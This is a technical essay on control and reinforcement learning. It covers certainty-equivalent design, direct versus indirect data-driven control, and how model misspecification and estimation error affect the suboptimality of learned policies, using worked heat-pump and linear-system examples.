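# Certainty Equivalence, Wrong World Models and the Case for Model-Free Policy Choice

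## Choosing a policy with a model of the system or without one

Control theory and reinforcement learning both study how to choose actions for a process that unfolds over time. Usually nobody has an exact description of the process, only records of its past behavior. The classical approach is to fit a model to these records and then compute the actions that would be best if the model were correct. Those actions can work badly when the model is wrong, which is one reason for the interest in methods that choose actions from the data without a model. It is unclear whether these methods eliminate the error or only remove the model in which an engineer could have looked for it.

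The designer of a house's heating controller might have a few weeks of indoor temperature and power readings. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One used model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead with a model, carries out the first action and then plans again. The other used reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a numerical reward to improve its behaviour. Compared with a constant setpoint, model predictive control saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and reinforcement learning saved 20.9%, but the confidence intervals were far too wide to rank them. The reinforcement learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

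Despite their different names, both controllers learned a model of how the house gains and loses heat and planned with it, so the trial provides little evidence about doing without a model. Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in homes, totalling 43 days, and all four used methods called model-free. But in three of them, the controller first trained in a computer simulation of the building, which is itself a model. Only the controller in the Leuven trial learned from the building alone.

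### Terms and notation

The *system* is the real process that the controller acts on, here the house with its heat pump. Control engineers call it the plant and reinforcement learning researchers call it the environment. At step t it is in a *state* xₜ, the controller takes an *action* uₜ, and the system moves to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ),

where wₜ stands for disturbances, such as somebody opening a window. A *policy* π maps what the controller has observed to an action, so that uₜ = π(xₜ) when it can observe the whole state. A controller is a policy.

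Control engineers usually minimise a *cost* J(π), the expected total of some penalty when the policy π runs on the real system. In reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter, about 100 for γ = 0.99. Apart from details such as discounting, the two formulations are the same problem with the sign reversed.

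*Identification* means fitting a model of the system to recorded inputs and outputs. A hat marks an estimate, so f̂ is a model of f. Much of the theory concerns linear systems, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, for which identification means estimating the matrices A and B to get Â and B̂.

A *world model* is a learned predictor of what the system will do next, given its state and an action, so the fitted equations for the house are already a small world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, gives the same core definition but notes that in computer vision the term often means a video or 3D generator. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

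The last piece of notation is the *suboptimality gap*. If π* is the best policy for the real system and π̂ is the one the designer arrived at, then

Gap(π̂) = J(π̂) − J(π*).

Both costs are costs on the real system. What the model predicts for π̂ does not enter into it.

### Two routes from data to a policy

The *indirect* route, called model-based in reinforcement learning, first fits a model to data and then derives a policy from the model. For a linear system, the first step can be ordinary least squares, which chooses Â and B̂ so that Âxₜ + B̂uₜ is as close as possible to the next state over the whole record. The second step solves the control problem for this model. Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021), in *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations*, write the two steps as nested optimisation problems. The inner problem picks the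 model that best fits the record, and the outer problem finds the control with the lowest cost under that model. This is convenient because both steps are well understood, but they point out that it is suboptimal in general. The outer problem also minimises only the predicted cost.

The *direct* route derives a policy from data or trials without an explicit model of the system. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) applies this label to model-free reinforcement learning, two methods of tuning controllers by feedback, and design from recorded trajectories. These methods differ widely, including in how model error enters them.

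**Computing a policy from stored data.** The modern form of this approach rests on Willems' fundamental lemma. If a system is linear and the recorded inputs varied enough, every trajectory of a given length that the system can produce is a weighted sum of segments of the recorded data. A controller can therefore search over the weights instead of predicting from a fitted  and B̂. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) repeats this search at every step. The designer estimates no parameters but still assumes that the system is linear.

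**Tuning a policy by trials.** The designer fixes the form of the policy but leaves some parameters θ open, runs the policy on the real system, measures the cost J(θ) and adjusts θ. Policy-gradient methods do this for neural networks by estimating the slope of J from sampled runs. Bayesian optimisation is used when there are only a handful of parameters and a few runs. It fits a model of how the cost depends on θ, but not of how the system changes from one step to the next.

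**Learning the value of actions.** The action value Q(x, u) is the expected return from taking action u in state x and choosing the best action ever after. In Q-learning, the agent revises its estimate after each step:

Q(xₜ, uₜ) ← Q(xₜ, uₜ) + α[rₜ + γ max Q(xₜ₊₁, u′) − Q(xₜ, uₜ)],

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions u′ and α is a learning rate. The bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate, based on the reward and state that actually followed, and the old one. The policy then picks the action with the highest value. The agent never predicts the next temperature. The Leuven controller worked on this principle, choosing between "on" and "off" after 15 days of interaction with the building.

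"Model-free" describes the learning rule, not where the experience comes from. An agent that learns action values in a simulator can inherit every one of the simulator's mistakes, even though its algorithm contains no model.

It is not settled which route does better. In *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026) call the relative advantages "insufficiently understood". They compared the two routes on a related task, using data to prove that a system that jumps between several linear modes is stable. With little noise, both routes gave a guarantee, but the indirect route needed less data. With more noise, only the indirect route gave a useful guarantee. The comparison used a single benchmark and did not involve choosing a policy, so I would not read it as a general ranking.

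### Trusting the estimate or allowing for its error

Whichever route the designer takes, there is a separate choice about how far to trust the result. In *certainty-equivalent design* the designer computes the policy as if the estimate were the truth. The name comes from a theorem about known linear systems, in which ignoring additive noise costs nothing, but an estimated system is not a known one. A *robust* design allows for a range of possible errors and pays for this with caution. Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021), in *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, treat this choice as independent of the choice between direct and indirect, which gives four combinations:

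| | Trusts the estimate | Allows for its error |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Fit Â and B̂, then compute the best policy for them | Fit a model with error bounds, then keep a safety margin that depends on the bounds |
| Direct | Compute the policy from recorded trajectories as if they had no noise in them | Do the same, with a penalty on solutions that are sensitive to the noise |

*Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) is an example of the direct and trusting kind, because its design leaves out an unknown noise term that appears in its equations. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) give an example of the indirect and robust kind in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, where they simulate a car crossing partly unknown terrain under a speed limit. The car broke the limit when it planned with only the model's average prediction. Adding a margin of two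 standard deviations reduced the violations but raised the control cost.

How wise it is to rely on certainty equivalence depends on the noise level. In simulations of a slightly unstable system by Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, the certainty-equivalence design had a median cost about 0.003% above the best achievable when noise was very low, compared with 0.35% for a robust design. At the highest noise level, the certainty-equivalence design stabilised the system in only 84% of runs, while the robust design always did. In the runs it did stabilise, the certainty-equivalence design still had the lower median cost, 26% above the best achievable compared with 63% for the robust design.

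### Errors that shrink with data and errors that do not

Suppose an electric heater warms a room by exactly 0.5 °C per kilowatt in an hour, and the designer wants a rise of 1 °C. The right setting is 2 kW, but the designer has to estimate the figure of 0.5 from recorded hours at 1 kW, each with a measuring error of about 0.5 °C. After 25 such hours, the average is typically off by 0.1. If the estimate is 0.4, the certainty-equivalent setting is 1/0.4 = 2.5 kW, and the room warms by 1.25 °C. After 2,500 hours, the typical error is 0.01, and an estimate that is too low by that much causes an overshoot of about 0.02 °C. This *estimation error* comes from limited or noisy data and shrinks as informative data accumulate.

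Now replace the heater with a heat pump that delivers less per kilowatt the harder it works, so that u kilowatts give a rise of 0.6u − 0.05u² for settings up to 6 kW. The record contains equally many hours at 2 kW (a rise of 1.0 °C) and at 4 kW (1.6 °C), and this time the measurements are perfect. The designer again assumes that the rise is some constant b times the power. Least squares gives

b = (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 1.6) / (2² + 4²) = 0.42,

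so the designer sets 1/0.42 ≈ 2.38 kW and the room warms by about 1.15 °C. A million more hours at the same two settings would leave b at 0.42. This is *misspecification*: no model in the class being fitted matches the system, and some error remains however much data there is.

Misspecification can also make a model's error bars unreliable. When Schoellig and colleagues fitted a wavy terrain profile with the wrong family of curves, the predictions were biased and the stated uncertainty was too small. A robust design that takes its safety margin from such a model may not protect against the errors that actually occur.

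### Avoiding an error and hiding it

A direct method *avoids* a model's error if the gap caused by the error disappears, and *hides* it if the gap remains but there is no explicit model in which to find the error. Comparing two policies this way requires only their costs on the real system, because the unknown J(π*) is the same in both gaps and cancels. With noisy data, one also has to check how the gap changes as the amount of data grows, because a direct method has estimation error of its own.

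The heat pump shows both outcomes. Suppose a stored-data controller treats any weighted sum of recorded hours as a possible hour. Five of the 2 kW hours minus two and a half of the 4 kW hours come to zero power and a rise of 1 °C, so the controller predicts heating without power. Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky warn that, with noisy data, an unprotected direct method may treat any desired trajectory as feasible, and the real result can be arbitrarily far from the predicted one. The weights therefore need some restriction. If the designer keeps them proportional to the recorded powers, the answer is 2.38 kW, exactly the setting that the fitted line gave, with the same overshoot. But the error is now hidden, because the designer has never written down b = 0.42 and so has no figure to check against new measurements.

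A controller that tries settings between 0 and 4 kW on the real heat pump, and keeps whichever comes closest to a 1 °C rise, will settle near 2 kW. It avoids the error because it doesn't need to assume that the rise is proportional to the power, but some evenings will be uncomfortable while it tries different settings.

Stored data can also be enough to avoid an error, without new trials. Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, studied noisy linear systems whose order, roughly the number of state variables, the designer does not know. Their indirect method, which fits a model first, fell short of optimal control however many experiments they added. Part of this gap came from how ordinary least squares handles noise, and another fitting method can reduce that part. The rest came from assuming too low an order, which a different fitting method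 cannot correct. Their direct method used only stored data, and its gap went to zero as the dataset grew, although the indirect method did better on small datasets.

By the test, the direct method avoided the misspecification. But Krishnan and Pasqualetti show that it relies on an implicit estimate of the system. For a plan of T steps, this implicit model had on the order of T² free parameters, while the number in the indirect model did not grow with T. The implicit model was flexible enough to include the real system, which was linear.

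Schoellig and colleagues tested DeePC on a simulated car, which is a linear system on flat ground. There, standard DeePC matched a planner with the exact model once the record reached 51 samples. On bumpy ground, with noisy measurements, an error remained even as the record grew. With suitable tuning, DeePC approached the performance of a planner whose explicit model wrongly treated the ground as flat.

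## What certainty equivalence guarantees when the model is nearly right

The theorem behind certainty-equivalent design assumes a known system, so the case for using the design with an estimated system rests on other results. Most of these date from 2019 or later, and they are fairly favourable to the practice as long as the estimate is close to the truth. The required accuracy varies enormously from one system to another.

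### The theorem and its proof

The *certainty equivalence theorem* concerns a linear system

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

with known A and B. The disturbances wₜ have mean zero and are independent of everything that happened before. The cost is quadratic, a sum of terms xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, where the matrices Q and R set the price of deviations in the state and of control effort. Under these conditions, the policy with the lowest expected cost is the one that would be best if there were no disturbances at all. The designer can cross out wₜ and solve an ordinary deterministic problem.

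Under certain conditions, a planner who maximises expected utility takes the same first action as one who replaces every uncertain quantity with its mean. The result covers only the first action, but this matters little in practice because the planner can solve the problem again in the next period. It comes from economics, where Herbert Simon proved a version in 1956 and Theil (1957) gave one for the first action of a plan in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) attribute the term to Simon but mention a similar result by Theil from 1954, whereas Theil, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, credited Simon with the first-period theorem and himself only with generalising it.

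The proof is short in the simplest case. A designer picks a number a, then a random quantity W with mean w̄ turns up, and the cost is (a − W)². Writing a − W as (a − w̄) + (w̄ − W) and squaring gives

(a − W)² = (a − w̄)² + (w̄ − W)² + 2(a − w̄)(w̄ − W).

On average the last term is zero, because a − w̄ is a fixed number and w̄ − W has mean zero. That leaves

E[(a − W)²] = (a − w̄)² + Var(W).

The designer controls only the first term, which is smallest at a = w̄. If a house will need either 1 kW or 3 kW with equal probability, the best setting is 2 kW, the same as if it were certain to need 2 kW. The uncertainty adds 1 to the expected cost of every setting, so it doesn't change which setting is best.

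For a problem with many steps, the same argument works backwards from the end. Suppose that x is a single number and that the best achievable cost from the next step onwards is Px² + p, with p a constant. The expected future cost of taking action u now is

E[P(Ax + Bu + w)²] + p = P(Ax + Bu)² + P·Var(w) + p.

The noise again adds a term without u. The best u is proportional to x, and the resulting cost is again a quadratic plus a constant, so the argument repeats one step earlier. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, point out that a decision maker in this position would prefer less noise, since noise raises the constant, but would act the same way with less of it.

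The theorem depends on the cost being quadratic. If the cost is instead the distance |a − W|, planning for the mean can lead to an expected cost up to three times the optimum. *Certainty equivalence* gives an example in which W is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, and the only available actions are −1 and +1. The mean of W is 0, which is equally close to both actions, so a designer who plans for the mean could pick +1. The expected cost of +1 is 2.96, while that of −1 is 1.

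### Noise in a known system is not error in the model

The proof breaks down when the uncertain quantity multiplies the action. Take the system x′ = 2x + bu + w, where x′ is the next state, and suppose that the designer does not know b but treats it as random, with mean b̄ and variance s². The expected square of the next state is

E[(2x + bu + w)²] = (2x + b̄u)² + s²u² + Var(w).

The term s²u² depends on the action. Looking one step ahead, the best action is −2b̄x/(b̄² + s²), which is smaller in magnitude than −2x/b̄, the best action if b̄ were the true value. With b̄ = 1 and s = 0.3, it is about −1.83x instead of −2x. So even with a linear system and a quadratic cost, uncertainty about the model changes the best action.

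Certainty-equivalent design ignores doubt about the model, so the guarantee of the theorem it is named after does not apply. As Hansen and Sargent note, the decision maker in Simon's and Theil's analysis is uncertain only about the future values of the noise, not about the model. They also derive a modified version of certainty equivalence for somebody who distrusts the model. That person forecasts with a distorted model, in which an imaginary opponent shifts the noise in the most harmful direction and is penalised for large shifts. The optimisation step is unchanged, but the decision rule now depends on how large the noise is.

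The *separation principle* is closely related to the theorem, and Hansen and Sargent use the two names for the same thing. When the controller receives only noisy measurements of the state, the separation principle lets the designer build the state estimator and the feedback rule independently and connect them without any loss. Certainty equivalence specifies that the feedback rule should be the one for a noise-free system. Separation can hold without certainty equivalence. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a cost that is not quadratic, the standard estimator (the Kalman filter) can still be the right one, but the best feedback rule generally depends on the noise level. Both principles assume that the equations of the system and the sensor are correct.

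### What a wrong estimate costs in one small system

Suppose x′ = 2x + bu + w, where the true value of b is 1 and the noise w has variance 1. Without control, x doubles at every step. The objective penalizes only x², so the designer can use as much input as needed. The designer knows the factor of 2 but has only an estimate b̂ of b.

In the model, the action u = −2x/b̂ cancels 2x exactly and leaves only the noise. The predicted average cost is therefore 1, whatever b̂ is. On the real system the cancellation is imperfect:

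x′ = cx + w, with c = 2(1 − 1/b̂).

The long-run average of x², V, satisfies V = c²V + 1, so the real cost is 1/(1 − c²). If |c| ≥ 1, the state never settles and the cost grows without limit.

| Estimate b̂ | c | Predicted cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | −0.105 | 1 | 1.011 |
| 0.9 | −0.222 | 1 | 1.052 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 0.7 | −0.857 | 1 | 3.77 |
| 0.6 | −1.333 | 1 | unstable |

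The predicted cost is no use as a warning, since it is 1 in every row. But the real cost is surprisingly forgiving at first. An estimate that is 5% too low raises it by about 1%, and one that is 10% too low raises it by about 5%. With e = 1 − b̂ for the error, the suboptimality gap is

4e² / [(1 − 3e)(1 + e)].

For small e this is close to 4e², so halving the error cuts the gap to a quarter. As e approaches one third, the denominator goes to zero and the gap grows without bound. Overestimates raise the cost less, because they lead to too little input instead of too much. At b̂ = 1.3 the real cost is only 1.27, and the loop remains stable until b̂ reaches 2.

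A designer who fears that b̂ is too low could use only three quarters of the input, u = −1.5x/b̂. The loop is then stable at b̂ = 0.6, with a cost of 1.33, but the cost is also 1.33 when the estimate is perfect. The smaller input also makes the loop less tolerant of overestimates, which now make it unstable at b̂ = 1.5 instead of 2.

### The gap grows with the square of the error

The same pattern holds for linear systems with many states and inputs. The standard problem here is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), in which the cost is quadratic and the controller can observe the whole state. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, assumed that the estimates  and B̂ are each within ε of the truth, measured in a matrix norm. They proved that, for small enough ε,

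Gap ≤ C₂ε² for the certainty-equivalent design,

and compared this with an earlier result by Dean and colleagues,

Gap ≤ C₁ε for a robust design,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the system and the cost but not on ε.

The square appears because the cost is flat near its minimum. An error of size ε in the model changes the policy by an amount proportional to ε, and a small change from the best policy has no first-order effect on the cost. Most of the proof establishes the bound on the policy change. Mania and colleagues bound how much the solution of the Riccati equation, which determines the matrix version of P above, can change when A and B change a little, and from this they bound the change in the policy and then in the cost. They also prove a square law for the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) problem, in which the controller gets only noisy measurements of part of the state. Their LQR theorem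 assumes that the cost puts a positive weight on control effort, so it doesn't strictly cover the small system above, although the gap there behaves the same way.

With N samples, the parameter error usually shrinks like 1/√N. A hundred times more data therefore reduces both the parameter error and the linear bound by a factor of 10, and the quadratic bound by a factor of 100.

These results hold only when ε is small, and the theory requires a much smaller ε to guarantee even a stable loop for the certainty-equivalent design than for the robust one. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. This agrees with simulations by Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, in which only the robust design stayed reliable at the highest noise level.

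The contrast between a square and a linear law partly reflected how well people had analysed robust design. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a robust design that minimises the largest gap over all models compatible with the data. They proved that its gap also shrinks like 1/N, with a worse constant than for certainty equivalence. The robust design may, however, need less data before its guarantee applies. Leaving out the terms that all methods share, the amount of data that suffices for certainty equivalence grows like ‖P‖¹⁰, where ‖P‖ measures how hard the system is to control even with the best policy. For the robust design, it grows like the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r², where r measures how much model error a stabilising controller can tolerate. Doubling ‖P‖ multiplies ‖P‖¹⁰ by 1,024 and ‖P‖⁴ by 16. These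 are sufficient amounts, and the true requirements could be far lower.

Fujinami and colleagues also analysed domain randomisation, a practice from robotics in which the designer optimises average performance over many randomly varied models. With a suitable spread of models, it matches the 1/N rate of certainty equivalence up to a constant factor. In their experiments, it needed an amount of data between what the other two methods needed to work well. So a designer can get some protection with small datasets without giving up efficiency with large ones.

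### When "small enough" is extremely small

In the small system above, the true b could be up to 50% larger than the estimate before the loop became unstable. Engineers call this kind of tolerance a *gain margin*. In continuous time, LQR guarantees that the loop remains stable whenever the actuator is more than half as strong as in the model, with no upper limit.

It was natural to hope for something similar in the LQG problem. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the matter with a counterexample, and the whole abstract reads "There are none." The example has two states and one noisy sensor. Let the real actuator be m times as strong as in the model. For the loop to be stable, it is necessary that

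1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

where f is the strength of the feedback and d is the strength with which the state estimator responds to new measurements. Hence m has to be below 1 + 1/(df). If the weight on the state and the intensity of the disturbance are both 1, then d and f are both about 4.24 and an actuator 5.6% too strong is enough to destabilise the loop. As the designer puts more weight on the state or assumes larger disturbances, d and f increase and the margin shrinks towards zero. With d = f = 10,000 it is one part in a hundred million.

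The estimator and the feedback in this design are each optimal for the model, and by the separation principle so is their combination. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design separately, and suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator might improve them.

### How much data any method needs

A tiny margin would be harmless if the model were easy to estimate accurately enough. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) worked out how much data this takes. In their setting, an algorithm turns a fixed record of N independent runs of the system into a policy. The result depends on two quantities.

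The first, H, measures how sensitive the design is to the model. When the best policy for an estimated parameter is run on the real system, its cost curves upwards as the estimate moves away from the truth. H is the second derivative of that cost with respect to the estimate, or a matrix of second derivatives if there are several parameters. In the small system the gap was about 4e², which is ½ × 8 × e², so H = 8.

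The second quantity, F, is the *Fisher information* in one recorded run, which measures how precisely the run determines the parameters. With N runs, the best estimate has a variance of about 1/(NF). Suppose the designer of the small system learns b from separate one-step trials that start at x = 0 with an input of 1. Each trial returns b plus noise of variance 1, so F = 1, and 400 trials determine b to within about 0.05.

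For a certainty-equivalent design based on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected gap approaches

½ Tr(HF⁻¹)/N

as N grows, provided that the resulting loops are stable. The trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so this sums sensitivity divided by information over the parameters. In the example it gives 8/(2 × 400) = 0.01, in line with the cost of 1.011 in the table for an error of 0.05.

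The main theorem of Lee and colleagues is a lower bound. For any algorithm and any small neighbourhood of the system of interest, there is a system in that neighbourhood on which the expected gap is at least

Tr(HF⁻¹)/(4N),

once N is large enough. In the example that is 0.005. The bound has to refer to a neighbourhood because an algorithm could ignore the data and always return the best policy for b = 1. That algorithm would be perfect at b = 1 and bad elsewhere.

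None of this depends on whether the algorithm fits a model. Two systems with b = 1 and b = 1.03 produce records that are very hard to tell apart after 400 trials. An algorithm that receives only the record will choose nearly the same policy in both cases, and that policy can't be the best one for both. Lee and colleagues make this precise by treating the best controller as the quantity to estimate and applying the van Trees inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can estimate a smooth function of an unknown parameter. The bound therefore also applies to direct methods that compute a controller from stored trajectories, and to history stacking, a common reinforcement learning technique in which the policy receives the last several observations instead of an estimated state.

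Certainty-equivalent design is within a factor of two of this lower bound, so if the model class is correct and data are plentiful, a direct method using the same data can improve on it very little. The direct method is still subject to estimation error, even though it doesn't fit a model.

The theorem covers only linear controllers that stay fixed after deployment and satisfy a common stability bound. It doesn't formally cover neural network policies, although the best LQG policy is linear. With small datasets, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better than any learning method. A method that runs new trials on the real system has more data than the existing record contains, so the bound for that record no longer limits it. The matching result for certainty equivalence assumes that the model class contains the real system, which is false under misspecification.

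### Fragile systems

Lee and colleagues used H and F to look for linear systems that are hard to learn to control. Their first example is a discrete-time system similar to Doyle's. It has two unstable states, one sensor and an unknown actuator strength, and a single number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. The table shows how the sensitivity grows in this example and four others.

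| System | What changes | Sensitivity H |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle-type, unstable without control | σ → 0 | 2048σ^(−3/2) |
| Doyle-type, stable without control | σ → 0 | 2.53σ^(−3/2) |
| Doyle-type, whole state observed | σ → 0 | 9σ^(−1/2) |
| First response in the wrong direction | ξ → 0 | at least of order ξ⁻⁷ |
| Sensor that mixes two states | s → ∞ | 86s |

In the first system, making σ a hundred times smaller makes H a thousand times larger. If the designer collects data with a fixed stabilising controller and no extra test signal, F approaches a constant, so the data requirement also grows a thousandfold. The cost of the best policy barely changes. The problem gets harder as the sensor gets better because precise measurements and a small penalty on control lead to a very aggressive policy. That policy leaves the loop with a component that is multiplied by 1 − √σ at each step. At σ = 0.0001,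 it shrinks by only 1% per step, so the effects of a modelling error persist. As in Doyle's case, adding fictitious noise makes the policy less aggressive but sacrifices some performance once there is enough data.

Partial observation makes the problem much worse. When the controller can observe the whole state, the same hundredfold reduction in σ increases H by only a factor of 10. The system's instability matters less, because the stable variant follows the same −3/2 power, although with a far smaller constant.

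The fourth system is non-minimum phase, which means that after a change of input, its output first moves away from where it will end up. F also grows here, but at most like ξ⁻³, so halving ξ increases the lower bound on the gap by a factor of about 16. In the last system, H grows while F falls like 1/s². Doubling s then requires eight times as much data for the same gap, even though the cost of the best policy levels off at 28. A much stronger test signal during data collection increased F by a factor of nearly 1,000, but F still fell like 1/s².

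Lee and colleagues describe the first example as contrived, and they do not estimate how common such systems are. But they note that similar sensitivities occur in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. At the least, a designer cannot judge whether a model is good enough from its prediction error alone. An error of 1% is negligible in the small system above, where H = 8, but in the first fragile system at σ = 0.01, H is about two million.

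### Nonlinear and partially observed systems

For nonlinear systems, the square law still holds if everything is smooth. In *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied systems whose equations the designer knows except for some parameters. Their algorithm first explores, then runs the certainty-equivalent policy for its current parameter estimate, updating the estimate after every episode. They measured *regret*, the total extra cost over N episodes compared with always using the best policy.

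If running the best policy produces enough information to identify the parameters, regret grows only like a power of log N. By the square law, the gap after n informative episodes is of order 1/n, and the sum of 1/n up to N is roughly log N. Otherwise, the algorithm has to keep deviating from the best policy to learn, and Wang and colleagues prove only that regret grows no faster than √N. Ignoring constants, log N is about 9 and √N is 100 when N = 10,000. Even for LQR, running the best policy generally does not identify the parameters when both A and B are unknown.

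This guarantee depends on smoothness assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that the equations are four times differentiable and that the best policy changes smoothly with the parameters near their true values. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses similar assumptions to bound the derivatives of the cost with respect to both the model and the policy. Without such bounds, a small error in the parameters could lead the optimiser to an entirely different policy, and we would have no reason to expect a gap of order ε².

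Two other papers deal with model predictive control. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) proves in a lemma that when the parameters change, the optimal planned cost increases by at most a small fraction of the original cost plus a multiple of the squared parameter error. The designer can choose a smaller fraction, but the multiple then gets larger. The lemma only compares planned costs with each other, so a guarantee about the real system needs further steps.

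Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, derive a limit on parameter error below which the loop is guaranteed to be stable. They also bound the ratio between the controller's cost on the real system and the cost of an ideal controller that knows the true model and plans infinitely far ahead. This bound depends on the parameter error and the planning horizon. With a perfect model, the bound is lowest when the controller plans as far ahead as possible. With an imperfect one, the designer can search for the horizon that minimises the bound, though Liu and colleagues recommend the result only as a starting point for tuning. They assume no disturbances and a model with the right resting point. A heating model with a constant bias, for example from an unmodelled draught, would violate the second assumption.

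Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, study errors in estimating the state. Their designer has a correct model but can't observe the state directly. The certainty-equivalent policy takes the best policy for a fully observed system and feeds it an estimate of the state. They bound how much worse this policy performs than the optimal one, in terms of the largest expected error of the estimate. If the costs and the system change at a limited rate as the state changes, the bound is proportional to the estimation error, not to its square. The bound can be very pessimistic. In the LQG problem, for example, the policy is optimal no matter how noisy the sensor is, provided the estimate is the conditional mean.

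Bozkurt and colleagues also point out a case in which a certainty-equivalent policy is plainly unsuitable. Suppose an operator has to open one of two valves, each equally likely to be the right one. Opening the wrong valve costs 10, and an inspection that reveals the right one costs 1. The policy treats the current guess as a fact, and if the guess were a fact, inspecting would waste money. So an operator who follows the policy never inspects and loses 5 on average, instead of the 1 that an inspection costs.

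## Model errors that more data does not remove

Under the square law, the gap shrinks as the estimate approaches the truth, which it does with more data if the model class is correct. If the class is wrong, the estimate still converges as data accumulate, but to a model that differs from the system. The remaining gap depends on that model, which depends partly on how the designer collected the data.

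### Where the fit settles

Least squares chooses the member of the model class with the smallest average squared error over the record. As the record grows, that average approaches the expected squared error under the data distribution, so the fit approaches the member that predicts best under that distribution. Similarly, Lee and colleagues point out that when the class excludes the true parameter, maximum likelihood identification converges to the member with the highest likelihood under the policy that collected the data. Neither criterion accounts for the cost function or the actions the designer will later choose between.

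Suppose an action u between 0 and 1 earns a payoff of u − u². The best action is 0.5, which earns 0.25. The designer doesn't know this and fits a straight line to a record of actions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of action and payoff divided by the variance of the action. In this record, the covariance of u with u² is 0.00533 and the variance of u is 0.01333, so the slope approaches 1 − 0.00533/0.01333 = 0.6. The line also has to pass through the average action, 0.2, and the average payoff, 0.147, which puts the intercept at 0.147 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.027. The limiting fit is therefore

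0.027 + 0.6u.

A planner that trusts this line picks u = 1, predicts a payoff of 0.627 and gets 0.

Within the range of the data, the line is never off by more than 0.027, so a test on fresh data from the same range would suggest that it fits well. The error bars don't reveal that the prediction at u = 1 is wrong either. If each recorded payoff has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after 10,000 records the usual formula gives that prediction a standard error of 0.007. More data would reduce the standard error without correcting the prediction.

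Data from the whole range 0 to 1 give a flat line at 0.167, which rates every action the same, so the planner cannot choose between them. Data from 0.6 to 1 give a slope of −0.6, and the planner picks u = 0, which also earns nothing. Each of these lines is the best fit to its own data.

The line that fits the data best may not lead to the best choice. Suppose the only available actions are 0.3 and 0.9, which actually earn 0.21 and 0.09. The line fitted to the first record favours 0.9. Any line that slopes downwards would favour 0.3, so a model that fits the record much worse would lead to a better choice. A designer who collected data at 0.3 and 0.9 would get a line with a slope of −0.2 and choose correctly, even though that line would still be wrong about most other actions.

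The heat pump from the first section behaves the same way. With records at 2 and 4 kW, the fitted constant was 0.42 and the room warmed by 1.15 °C instead of 1 °C. Records at 1 and 2 kW would have given a constant of 0.51, a setting of 1.96 kW and a rise of 0.98 °C. The model class is equally wrong in both cases, but the second set of records lies closer to the setting the designer needs.

Averaging over many models doesn't solve the problem if they all share the same flaw. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) use stored data to compute a probability distribution over models of the environment, then look for the policy with the best average return under that distribution. They prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. The proof bounds the gap by the average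 divergence between the models in the distribution and the true dynamics. In a misspecified class, that divergence cannot fall to zero, so the bound stops shrinking. For instance, a probability distribution over straight lines would concentrate around 0.027 + 0.6u as the first record grew.

### One wrong assumption and three different outcomes

Data collection can have a more surprising effect when there is feedback. In the small system from the previous section, x′ = 2x + bu + w, the true value of b is 1 and the noise w has variance 1. This time the designer takes b = 0.6 from a faulty data sheet and estimates only the coefficient of x, whose true value is 2.

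If the designer collects the data with the policy u = −1.5x, the real system follows x′ = 0.5x + w. The model describes the same data as x′ = (â − 0.9)x + w, so the fit settles at â = 1.4. The certainty-equivalent policy is then u = −(1.4/0.6)x, or about −2.33x. Other ways of collecting data lead to other policies:

| Inputs during data collection | Limit of â | Resulting policy | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
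| Random, unrelated to the state | 2 | −3.33x | unstable |
| u = −1.5x | 1.4 | −2.33x | 1.125 |
| u = −2x | 1.2 | −2x | 1, the best possible |

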